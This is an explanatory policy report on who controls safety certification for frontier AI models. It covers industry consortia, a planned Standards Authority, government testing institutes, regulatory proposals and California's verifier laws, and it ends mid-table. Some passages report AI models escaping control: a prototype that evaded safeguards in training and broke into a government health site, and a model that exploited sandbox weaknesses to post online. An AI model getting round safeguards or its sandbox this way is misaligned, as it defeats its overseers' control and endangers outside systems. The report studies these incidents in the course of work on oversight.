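# Who controls shared safety certification standards for frontier AI developers

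## What shared safety certification is and who takes part in it

Under shared safety certification, several AI developers accept one written set of safety requirements, and outside assessors check whether each developer meets them. Similar arrangements have covered buildings and electrical goods for decades, but none yet covers the most capable general-purpose AI models. Companies, standards committees and governments are each building parts of one, and they disagree about who should control which part.

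Shared safety certification mainly concerns frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Everyone counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them, but how many others to include is disputed. Pressure on these companies rose in 2026 after a string of hacking incidents involving their models. In one case, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), a prototype OpenAI model got round its safeguards during training in June and broke into an Australian government health site. OpenAI told the government in September, in a message to a general inbox that staff check once a day.

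Certification has a fairly settled meaning outside AI. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps* defines it as an independent body attesting that an organisation, or its personnel, systems or products, meets specified standards or requirements. Much of the dispute over certification for frontier AI is about how independent the body is and who specifies the standards or requirements.

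### From a requirement to a certificate

Larkfield, an invented developer, is about to start selling a new model. One worry is that a customer could use it to break into computer networks.

Certification starts with a standard, a written set of requirements. Suppose the standard that applies to Larkfield requires a developer to establish, before release, that its model does not give substantial help with cyberattacks. The standard-setter might be a committee of national experts, a ministry, or a consortium (an organisation of several firms or bodies that write standards together). Larkfield may have taken part in the writing. Nobody can test a model against this requirement until someone defines "substantial".

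Somebody therefore has to write criteria, meaning the specific tests, thresholds and evidence that decide whether Larkfield meets the requirement. Suppose the criteria call for fifty practice networks, a model fails if it breaks into more than 10 per cent of them, and Larkfield's model has a 4 per cent chance of success each time it attacks a network. With one attempt per network, it will break into two of the fifty on average and pass. With ten independent attempts per network, its chance of getting into each one at least once is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34 per cent, so it will break into about seventeen and fail. Whoever sets the number of attempts therefore largely determines whether the same model passes the same standard.

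The number of attempts is only one of a test's settings. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what a frontier assessment increasingly needs to disclose: the system tested, its access to tools and the software harness that runs it, the methods used to draw out its capabilities, the resources available, and the checks on the results. The criteria can fix each of these in advance or leave it to whoever runs the test.

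Before any testing begins, an accreditor approves the assessors who may do it. Larkfield's accreditor might require staff with experience of testing frontier models. That sounds sensible, but it would also limit the work largely to people who have already worked for frontier developers or alongside them. Industry groups sometimes act as the accreditor. The FIDO Alliance, a consortium for secure log-in and identity technology, runs its own certification programme. Under its policy for laboratories that test document authenticity, the Alliance's secretariat assesses each laboratory's application, and the laboratory's evaluators must take the Alliance's training and pass its knowledge test (FIDO Alliance, 2021). This arrangement is not improper and should help to keep incompetent laboratories out, but it means that the same organisation runs the certification programme and chooses the testers.

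Larkfield now hires an accredited assessor, who decides how hard to test the model and how to interpret an ambiguous run, such as one where the model found a network's weak point but didn't exploit it. Larkfield picks and pays the assessor. It may also choose which version of the model to hand over, whether to switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, and how many weeks of access to allow. Good criteria would settle these last three points beforehand, but Larkfield decides any that the criteria leave open.

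If the results clear the threshold, Larkfield gets its certificate, the assessor's formal statement that the model has met the criteria. Someone must also decide how long the certificate lasts, whether an update to the model voids it, and who can withdraw it. Rules like these make up a certification scheme, and a body can write criteria without owning the scheme that uses them. The Appia Foundation, a consortium that launched in June 2026 to write assessment criteria for AI, says its Steering Committee will decide whether the Foundation develops or owns schemes.

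A safety certificate has an effect only when people or organisations act on it. These relying parties could include a bank that buys only certified models, an insurer that charges less to cover them, a cloud provider that refuses to host uncertified ones, or a government that makes certification a condition of sale. Armilla AI, an insurer, helped found Appia because insurers can use certification in this way. Its chief executive said in the launch announcement from Appia's non-profit host, the Linux Foundation (2026), that shared criteria make AI systems more insurable and let underwriters price the risk.

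The consequences can also reach beyond the first buyer. Clubic's *Comment la fondation Appia (ARM, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft...) compte imposer ses règles* gives the example of a recruitment tool. One company develops the language model, a second adapts it to evaluate candidates, a contractor connects it to the personnel system, and the employer's staff configure it. Under Appia's plan for "evidence pass-through", the later companies could rely on what the model's developer had already demonstrated, while staying accountable for their own part. This avoids a great deal of duplicated testing, but it also means that a mistake or a lenient interpretation in Larkfield's assessment would pass into every product that other firms build on its model.

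### Losing the text and keeping control

A company that loses the argument over the wording of a standard has several later chances to weaken it. Suppose a parliament imposes the cyberattack requirement on Larkfield over the company's objections. If Larkfield and its peers then write the criteria, they can settle on one attempt per network. If they lose the argument over the criteria but control accreditation, they can approve only assessors they like. If they lose both, they may still persuade the government to make publishing the result the only consequence of a failed test.

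A government that had no hand in drafting a private standard can still make compliance with it a condition of doing business. A large cloud provider can do much the same by contract, without legislation. The standard's text still matters, because even the most demanding assessor has no grounds to fail Larkfield on cyberattacks if the standard contains no requirement about them.

Appia is a real example of the split between text and tests. International standards bodies write the underlying requirements, and Appia's members turn them into criteria that an assessor can apply. The Foundation describes this work as a connecting layer, not another set of rules. That is accurate for the text of the requirements, but in the Larkfield example, whether the model passed depended on the criteria. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the thirteen founding members, and Clubic observed that the founders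 are writing rules they will have to follow themselves. The founders also include assessment firms, an insurer and industrial companies that use models built by others, so the AI developers do not write the rules alone.

### Four things that people call a standard

Larkfield could face four quite different documents, all of which go by the name of "standard" in ordinary conversation.

One is its own safety framework. OpenAI, for example, has a Preparedness Framework, in which it defines the most serious risks from its models and how it will manage them. It also has a public Frontier Governance Framework, which applies parts of that approach to specific regulatory obligations such as incident response and security controls. However detailed and demanding a framework is, the company writes it, interprets it and can change it. An outside auditor could check that Larkfield had followed its framework,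 but could do very little if Larkfield raised its threshold the week before the audit.

No single company can change a consortium standard alone, because the members have to agree on changes. Appia's specifications roughly fit this category, although the Foundation keeps the word "standard" for the documents it builds on. The specifications have two layers, one covering what an organisation must do and the other how an assessor evaluates it. Working groups open to all members are still drafting them, and the Foundation intends the results to be public and free to use. A consortium cannot fine anyone, but its standard binds a company through membership, contracts or customers' expectations.

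Formal international standards come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), in which national standards organisations take part. The main example for AI is ISO/IEC 42001. According to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre*, it provides requirements for AI management systems, while a companion document, ISO/IEC 23894, offers guidance on managing AI risk. An assessor can certify an organisation against requirements but not against guidance.

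A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities, procedures and records that an organisation uses to run its work. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would therefore show a buyer that Larkfield has a process for identifying and handling risks such as cyber misuse, and follows it, but not how many of the fifty practice networks the model broke into. A company can hold a genuine certificate that has almost no bearing on whether a particular model is dangerous, and this is probably the easiest thing to get wrong about AI certification at present.

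Certification requires more than a published standard. Eswatini's national standards authority and its partner AICE Africa launched a centre in October 2026 that plans to draw on both ISO/IEC documents, but any certification service there will also depend on validated assessment methods, qualified staff and suitable accreditation arrangements.

The last of the four is a legal requirement, which the state can back with penalties. Australia is preparing one. In November 2026 its government announced that frontier AI companies operating in the country would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation of their models, report incidents rapidly and publish safety frameworks. A new regulator would enforce these duties, with technical expertise from the Australian AI Safety Institute. The government plans to impose them through the "Australian AI Standards",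 which, despite the name, would be legally binding. The law firm Piper Alderman notes in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) that the announcement came with no draft legislation, no start date and no thresholds for deciding which companies or models are covered. In terms of the Larkfield example, Australia has outlined the requirement and promised a consequence but has yet to set most of the criteria.

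The categories overlap. The Appia Foundation expects that some of its specifications may become formal standards if the relevant bodies adopt them, and a legislature can refer to a formal standard instead of writing its own technical rules. But conforming to a specification does not automatically satisfy a legal obligation. The foundation calls conformity with its specifications "a technical result, not a legal status", and the authority that imposes the obligation decides whether it has been met.

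### Who is active now

| Body | Who takes part | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Large developers; Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded it | Safety guidance and technical reports |
| Appia Foundation | Thirteen founding members, including model developers, industrial users, assessors and an insurer | Assessment criteria, now in draft |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning it | Nothing yet; intended to set safety standards and qualifications for auditors |
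| Open Secure AI Alliance | More than 100 companies, including NVIDIA and Microsoft | Shared tools for AI safety and cyber defence |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | European national standards bodies and their experts | European standards to support the EU's AI Act |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Part of the US Commerce Department | Model tests, methods and guidance |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Part of the UK government | Model tests and safety research |

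None of these bodies issues safety certificates for frontier models today. The Frontier Model Forum publishes guidance. Appia and JTC 21 write documents that assessors could later use, and the two government institutes test models without certifying them. The Open Secure AI Alliance builds tools, but at its launch it had announced no integrated platform or release schedule, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Industry Leaders Launch Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026). The Standards Authority for Frontier AI was still a plan in September 2026, when The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Private certification firms do issue certificates against ISO/IEC 42001, but these cover management systems rather than models.

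CAISI and AISI come closest to the assessor in the Larkfield story. Both have testing partnerships with OpenAI, which says their work on frontier capabilities and on safeguards against biological misuse led to concrete improvements in its systems. OpenAI's account deserves some caution because its own systems were being tested, but it does show that government staff are examining frontier models before any certification scheme is in place. Their findings can inform a developer or a minister, but they are not a certificate, which would need agreed criteria and a formal statement that the model had met them.

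It is unclear how much of this work CAISI can take on. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* reports that some members of the group planning the new standards authority think CAISI lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly, and want the authority to run additional evaluations. OpenAI has publicly called for a stronger CAISI that would both evaluate models and support independent assessors. The two ideas are compatible in principle, but in practice an understaffed CAISI would leave more of the testing to organizations that can pay for it, such as the developers.

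Three positions have formed on who should control the chain. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body that the largest developers would lead. A second camp wants public authorities to control the standards and enforce them with penalties. Smaller companies and developers of open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download and change) want safety arrangements that their biggest competitors do not control. The disagreement depends on four questions: how far dominant members can steer a consortium's criteria, how the conditions of membership and certification change everyone else's bargaining power, whether industry-run certifiers become lax, and when competitors who set standards together break competition law.

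## The case for a standards body led by the largest developers

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body with no government supervisor. It grew out of a proposal for a government-supervised body, which Demis Hassabis, co-founder and then chief executive of Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), published as a personal essay on 14 July 2026.

Hassabis wanted to replace the kind of intervention the US government made in June, when it used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, overnight. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted.

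### Hassabis's proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that the standards body choose and regularly update a set of benchmarks. A model that clears certain thresholds on them would count as "frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether it is open or closed, and its maker would become a "Frontier Lab". Start-ups and academics whose models fall short would be exempt. Larkfield, the invented developer from the previous section, could therefore enter or leave the scheme when the body revised its thresholds, without changing its model.

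Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 covers a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains. Hassabis's definition would cover a small company with an exceptional model, but Anthropic's would not.

The essay proposes that Frontier Labs at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. It sets no minimum, so a lab that submitted its model two days before launch would still be taking part. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, describes the period as at least 30 days, but the essay gives 30 days as the maximum.

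The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and other high-risk areas. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories would take part where national security is at stake. The body could also check AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, for signs of deception and attempts to get round safeguards. It would revise the tests often, perhaps quarterly at first.

The labs would help develop the first tests. Later the body should have enough technical staff to write "held-out" tests, which the labs do not see in advance. These tests are meant to prevent overfitting, where a model does well on the test without becoming safer in general. If Larkfield knew the fifty practice networks beforehand, it could train its model to leave those fifty alone and still have a model that breaks into other networks.

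Once the protocol had proved effective and robust, a frontier model would have to pass it before deployment in the US market. Hassabis thinks this could follow quickly, but he does not say who would decide that the protocol was ready. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who now directs research at the non-profit LawZero, criticised the scheme for being voluntary, although he understood the pragmatic case for it. Kahn reports that he wanted a precise roadmap to a mandatory scheme and independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

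Industry would provide most of the money. Hassabis wants a large budget because the body would have to compete for technical staff and pay for the computing power that large-scale testing needs. In his essay, he promises a board that includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives. In his interview with Axios, he described a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. An independent majority is a much stronger commitment, because independent experts could be outvoted if they held only a minority of seats.

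Besides testing, the proposed body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if the risks became serious enough. No lab could safely slow down alone if it expected the others to carry on, but an agreement among competitors to hold back their products raises antitrust questions.

The essay won support from people who rarely agree. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, Sam Altman of OpenAI called it thoughtful, and Elon Musk called it a good starting point for discussion. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who generally opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI.

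### From federal oversight to a private plan

The US administration was considering a similar body at the time. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator, Eastland and Cook report in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*. The regulator would have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises US securities markets. Wall Street firms, which feared AI-driven cyberattacks and were among the relying parties discussed earlier, would have had a larger part in setting the safety standards alongside the AI companies.

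Officials then circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation (an industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for its members), The Information reported in *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. By 28 August the order had reportedly stalled (Hess, 2026, *US still pinning down AI approach*).

Accounts of the reason differ, though both could be true. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal story republished by the Hindustan Times, says that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Musk took their concerns about an industry-funded regulator to President Trump and stalled it. Musk's involvement suggests that his praise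 in July committed him to little.

The White House asked Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a consensus within the industry, and it put off any government role until they had one, according to Asianet Newsable. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that the three were already discussing a standards body when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called for coordination on testing and auditing.

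Amodei made that call in an essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he set out three steps: embedding outside evaluators in the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it.

Embedded evaluators could fill a large gap in Hassabis's scheme. His review begins at most 30 days before release, but a model can do damage long before anyone plans to release it. The prototype that broke into an Australian government health site in June was still in training. Kahn describes another unreleased OpenAI model that spent an hour during internal testing finding and exploiting weaknesses in its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) to post a result on the public internet. A test just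 before launch would have come too late in both cases. An evaluator inside the company might have noticed, depending on what the company let them see.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information reported the body's tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and its plan to proceed without government oversight.

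### What the Authority would do, and for whom

Under the reported plan, the Authority's main jobs would be to support outside organisations that test models before deployment, to write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents, to define how the labs' existing voluntary commitments should work in practice, and to set qualifications for independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should also test models itself, alongside CAISI, the government testing centre.

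Setting the auditors' qualifications, which the previous section called accreditation, may be the most powerful of these jobs. It could also apply to the embedded evaluators. If the Authority decides who counts as qualified, a laboratory that promises to admit outside evaluators will be choosing from a list it helped draw up.

The Authority would also set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 李 reports that the first round would probably leave out Meta and many open-source developers, but that the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The planners had not yet decided how membership would work, so it was unclear whether developers subject to the standards would get a vote on them. Some people in the industry worry that the Authority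 could become a barrier to entry and make it hard for some competitors, especially open-source developers, to help write the standards.

The working group considered well-known people from both US parties for the top posts. Asianet Newsable lists Sriram Krishnan, a former AI policy adviser to the Trump administration, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, as possible chief executives. Former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and venture capitalist David Friedberg were on a shortlist for chair. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. According to 李, the group had not approached everyone on the list, and some may no longer be under consideration.

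The Authority still appears to be a plan in December 2026. One machine-written web page claims that it formally launched around the start of October, but none of the three companies seems to have announced it. The date is also hard to believe because, in the last week of September, the planners were reportedly hoping to launch around the turn of the year and had not settled the membership rules or decided whether the body would test models.

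Since then, the companies have mostly acted separately. Anthropic has shared with members of Congress a draft federal bill that would have outside evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, regularly review the largest developers. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", which commits them to common technical standards and some independent testing. Google did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

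Hassabis stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive in August and became its chair, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026), so he no longer runs the laboratory whose participation he was offering. He still argues for international standards. On 4 December he backed a set of AI principles that King Charles III launched at Buckingham Palace with executives from all three companies present, but the principles are not designed to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

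### Why developers might do this better than anyone else

The best case for putting the largest developers in charge begins with expertise. Few people know how to elicit a frontier model's hidden capabilities, and most of them have worked at the companies that build these models. The US government has had trouble hiring and keeping them. Kahn reports that CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had earlier replaced its original choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic. A government that rejects candidates for having worked at a frontier developer will have very few to choose from. An industry body could hire these experts and pay them what they would earn elsewhere.

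A private body could also change its tests quickly, because it would not have to wait for a legislature or a public consultation when a new model made last quarter's test useless. Hassabis told Axios in July that he wanted the body running within months, ideally before the end of the year. That timetable has slipped, but much of the delay came from the attempt to involve the government.

Good testing requires access to things a company guards closely. An assessor might need the unreleased model with its safety filters switched off, and perhaps records of its behaviour during training. Those records could help a rival, and the model would be dangerous if someone stole it. A developer will probably share more with a body whose security rules it helped to write. But this argument is strongest for the founders. Larkfield might be much less willing to give its unreleased model to an organisation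 led by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

A developer that tests thoroughly can also lose sales to rivals that don't. Suppose Larkfield and one rival each expect to earn $50 million from a new model, and thorough testing costs $10 million. A firm that skips the tests launches earlier and takes $20 million of sales from a rival that runs them. But each untested launch costs both firms $15 million, because attacks and emergency government orders damage the whole industry.

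Each firm ends up with $40 million if both test and $20 million if neither does. If only Larkfield tests, it gets $5 million and its rival gets $55 million. Larkfield therefore earns more by skipping the tests whatever its rival does, and the rival faces the same choice. Both skip them, and each ends up with $20 million less than if both had tested. A shared rule that neither can escape fixes this without relying on either company's goodwill.

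The figures are invented, but this kind of harm to other firms does happen. The order against Anthropic in June led OpenAI to restrict its own launch. I find this the most persuasive part of the case, but it also exposes the plan's main weakness, which is that the rule works only if it binds the rival. Every member can see that a developer outside the scheme can still collect the $55 million.

### What FINRA has that the Authority would lack

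Both Hassabis and the companies took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for US brokerage firms, examines them and punishes those that break the rules. The firms fund it, which shows that an industry can pay for its own regulator, but FINRA's authority over them rests largely on federal law.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The Authority, as reported |
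|---|---|---|---|
| Board | More public than industry members; some seats reserved for small firms | Independent majority, with open-source representatives | No rules announced |
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers that deal with the public | Voluntary review, then a duty to pass | Undecided |
| Approval of rules | SEC | Federal oversight, agency not named | No government role |
| Review of penalties | SEC, then the federal courts | Not specified | No penalties announced |

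FINRA's by-laws require its public governors to outnumber its industry governors, and a public governor cannot have a material business relationship with a broker. Small, medium-sized and large firms each elect governors to their own reserved seats. The Authority could adopt all of these rules without help from Congress, so the board is the easiest difference from FINRA to fix. A strict rule on business ties would also settle in advance how to treat candidates with links to a founding company, such as a seat on the board of its foundation.

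Compulsory membership is much harder to copy. The Securities Exchange Act requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join a registered securities association, and FINRA is the only one, so a broker that FINRA expels generally has to close. If the Authority expelled Larkfield, Larkfield could keep selling its model unless its customers or cloud provider objected. An executive order alone probably could not change that, because a general requirement for private developers to join would need a basis in legislation.

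The same Act gives the SEC control over FINRA's rules. The SEC can amend the rules on its own initiative. FINRA also files most proposed changes with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and then approves or rejects them. Competitors of the largest brokers can therefore object before a rule takes effect. The Authority's reported plan includes no equivalent process.

This supervision takes time. The SEC can spend up to 240 days on a contested rule, while Hassabis wants to revise the tests about every 90 days. A supervised AI body could avoid the delay by submitting only its general standards for approval and changing the tests without it. But whether Larkfield's model passed depended on the number of attempts per network, so a supervisor who reviewed only the standards would miss the choice that determined the result.

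A federal appeals court has also limited what FINRA can do before the government reviews its decisions. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), FINRA had accused Alpine, a Utah brokerage, of violating an earlier order against the firm, and had begun a fast-track proceeding that could have expelled it before the SEC reviewed the case. The court ruled that Alpine was likely to succeed in arguing that this was unconstitutional. It reasoned that a private body may help exercise government power only under a government agency's supervision, and that SEC review would be of little use after the firm had closed. The court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the case or the time for seeking review had run out.

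The ruling was preliminary and narrow. It let FINRA continue its hearing and did not declare FINRA unconstitutional. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2025.

*Alpine* would hardly affect the Authority in its planned form, because a voluntary private body exercises no government power. It would matter at the next stage of Hassabis's proposal, when a model that failed the tests could not enter the US market. A failure would then have the force of law, and a developer could argue that a federal agency must be able to review it before it takes effect. The argument would be strongest for a start-up with a single product, which could face closure as Alpine did, and weaker for Google, which could survive the loss of one model.

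Alpine could stay in business while it waited for the SEC's review. If an AI developer could likewise keep selling during a review, a model that had failed its safety tests would be on the market for months. Congress could instead require approval before release, but that would closely resemble the licensing regime the Trump administration has said it does not want.

Supporters of the Authority can reply that FINRA did not begin with all these powers either. Its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, registered with the SEC in 1939, and brokers did not legally have to join it until 1983. The Authority could likewise develop tests and train auditors now, so that a working system is ready when the government wants one. Some of the companies' representatives still hope for a relationship with the government, according to Asianet Newsable, and Anthropic's draft bill would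 create a federal register of outside evaluators. Amodei has gone further, calling for a federal agency with the power to block unsafe models.

The history supports starting with voluntary membership, but it gives less support for operating without a supervisor. The SEC oversaw the dealers' association from the beginning. The law also let members refuse outsiders the trade discounts they gave one another, so staying out was legal but expensive. The Authority would start without a supervisor and, as far as anyone has reported, without a comparable incentive to join.

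Supporters have a better reply, which is that a government-supervised version was not available. The companies asked for federal oversight and the White House told them to find consensus first, so the realistic alternative for now may be more improvised orders like the one in June. That is a good reason to begin without the government, but it does not bring the companies much closer to federal oversight, because Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk helped to stop the federal plan, and an agreement among Google, OpenAI and Anthropic is not the industry consensus the White House requested.

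## The case for public authority over the standards

Supporters of public authority object that Larkfield could still sell its model if the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI failed it. They also object that the government would have no say if the Authority passed a model that government scientists considered dangerous. Most of them agree that developers know a great deal about testing and should help design the tests, but they want a government to make the final decision.

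Supporters of public authority disagree about how much of the work the government should do itself. Some want an agency that sets or approves the requirements and can stop a release. Others want the government to approve several private verifiers and let developers choose among them.

### An agency that can stop a release

In early June 2026, the Trump administration issued an executive order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), the order focuses on voluntary preclearance, which lets each developer decide whether to seek the government's view before a release.

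In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (10 June), Dario Amodei of Anthropic welcomed the order but argued for going much further, with a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Compulsory tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three risks. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Amodei had previously supported laws that required only disclosure, because in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear which tests a law should require. He thinks the risks are now clear enough for binding rules.

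Anthropic (2026) explains how this might work in a framework published alongside the essay. A developer would test its own models, publish a risk report at least every six months, and engage at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, test the developer's most capable models, and say in a published review whether it disagreed with the developer's main conclusions.

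A government agency could then act on any of four grounds:

- The developer had not completed and published the required documents.
- The evaluator was not sufficiently qualified or disinterested.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm.

The remedies would include fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the violation, and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

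Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes Amodei's plan as a federal agency that could block releases from its first day. Anthropic's framework is more cautious. It allows policymakers to begin with lighter powers and offers them several safeguards against overreach. One of these would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of a model's risk. Suppose Larkfield's evaluator tests the model competently but misses a weakness that government scientists then find. Under this safeguard, the agency could not block the model because of that finding. Its power to block would therefore depend heavily on how good the evaluators were.

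Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would leave more of the judgement to the government. Under its proposal, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a federal regulator would write minimum standards, and every covered developer would publish a safety framework that meets them. Examiners would check whether the framework is adequate and whether the developer follows it. Private verifiers may eventually help check compliance, but only the government may judge whether a framework is adequate. This would address the problem in the first section, where Larkfield raised its own threshold the week before an audit. An auditor who checked only compliance would have to accept the new threshold, but examiners under ARI's proposal could reject it.

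ARI also wants an emergency power to halt the development, internal use or release of a model. An order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

ARI and Anthropic would cover different companies. Suppose a developer trained its model with 2 × 10²⁶ computing operations and spent $150 million on training in the past year. It earned $80 million from AI and spent $400 million on AI research. ARI would cover this developer because it exceeds the thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs. Anthropic has a lower computing threshold, 10²⁵ operations, but would exempt the developer because it falls short of both $500 million in revenue and $1 billion in research spending.

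### Public authority without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, would require a government evaluation but let the developer decide whether to release the model. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models and recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. CAISI would also write standards for outside assessors and certify them.

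The evaluation would have a legal deadline, and if CAISI missed it, the developer could release the model without penalty. Suppose CAISI had one team, each evaluation took 30 days, the law allowed 60, and five developers submitted models on the same day. The team would finish two in time, and developers could release the other three unevaluated. Khan argues more generally that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

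Two think-tank proposals focus on who designs the system. At the G7 summit in June, a month before his essay, Hassabis called for a US-led standards body. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urges governments to accept the offer if civil society takes part, governments oversee the process and the results are enforceable. One precedent it cites is the Financial Action Task Force, whose standards against money laundering are formally voluntary, although financial markets shun countries that ignore them. Brookings also wants standards for how AI companies treat competitors, including access to computing power. The article discloses that Google and Meta are among Brookings' donors, but its recommendations would impose more obligations on both companies than the original offer would.

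*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), published by the Council on Foreign Relations, focuses mainly on funding. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at the federal standards institute. The paper proposes keeping all industry money out of the process that defines "safe" and "tested". AI companies could pay for shared testing infrastructure, but institutions with a record of public-interest work, such as RAND and the Center for Democracy & Technology, would run the evaluations. One agreement would cover both multiyear funding and access to models, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either.

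They also advise certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, because a certificate for one version of a model soon goes out of date. This is sensible when models are updated often, but it has the same weakness as management-system certificates unless the monitoring also tests the model itself.

### Private verifiers with public approval

Amodei would also accept private verifiers that the government authorises and inspects, an approach he calls "regulatory markets". Several verifiers could develop different tests, and the government would need fewer specialists of its own. California has enacted a mild form of this.

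Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a non-profit, as the source of SB 813. The California Assembly analysed an earlier version of the bill that would have had a new state commission write both minimum and advanced safety standards. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes another early version that could have given developers some protection from lawsuits over certified models. The legislature dropped the commission and the legal protection.

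The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". Applicants must tell the agency which benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use, so they write many of the criteria and the agency decides whether their approach is good enough. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

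A verifier may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The agency can suspend or remove a verifier for conflicts of interest, poor records or misleading reports. However, developers do not have to hire a verifier, and a failed assessment does not block a release. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, evidence that an audit took place is relevant but does not settle the case.

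AB 1405 regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts the AI audits it covers must be registered with the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors pay annual fees, the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version prohibits seeking or accepting such a job only while the audit is under way, so Larkfield could offer its auditor a job the day after receiving the report.

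Amodei groups Illinois's SB 315 with California's earlier SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as transparency legislation, which requires developers to disclose their own safety procedures and report serious incidents. OpenAI treats the three laws as the foundation for a federal law, whose minimum requirements would include an annual outside audit. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own framework and internal controls. ARI objects that the current state laws do not guarantee that a developer's framework is adequate.

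The proposals and SB 813 divide control very differently:

| Proposal or law | Who writes the criteria | Who approves verifiers | Who pays | What a failed check triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
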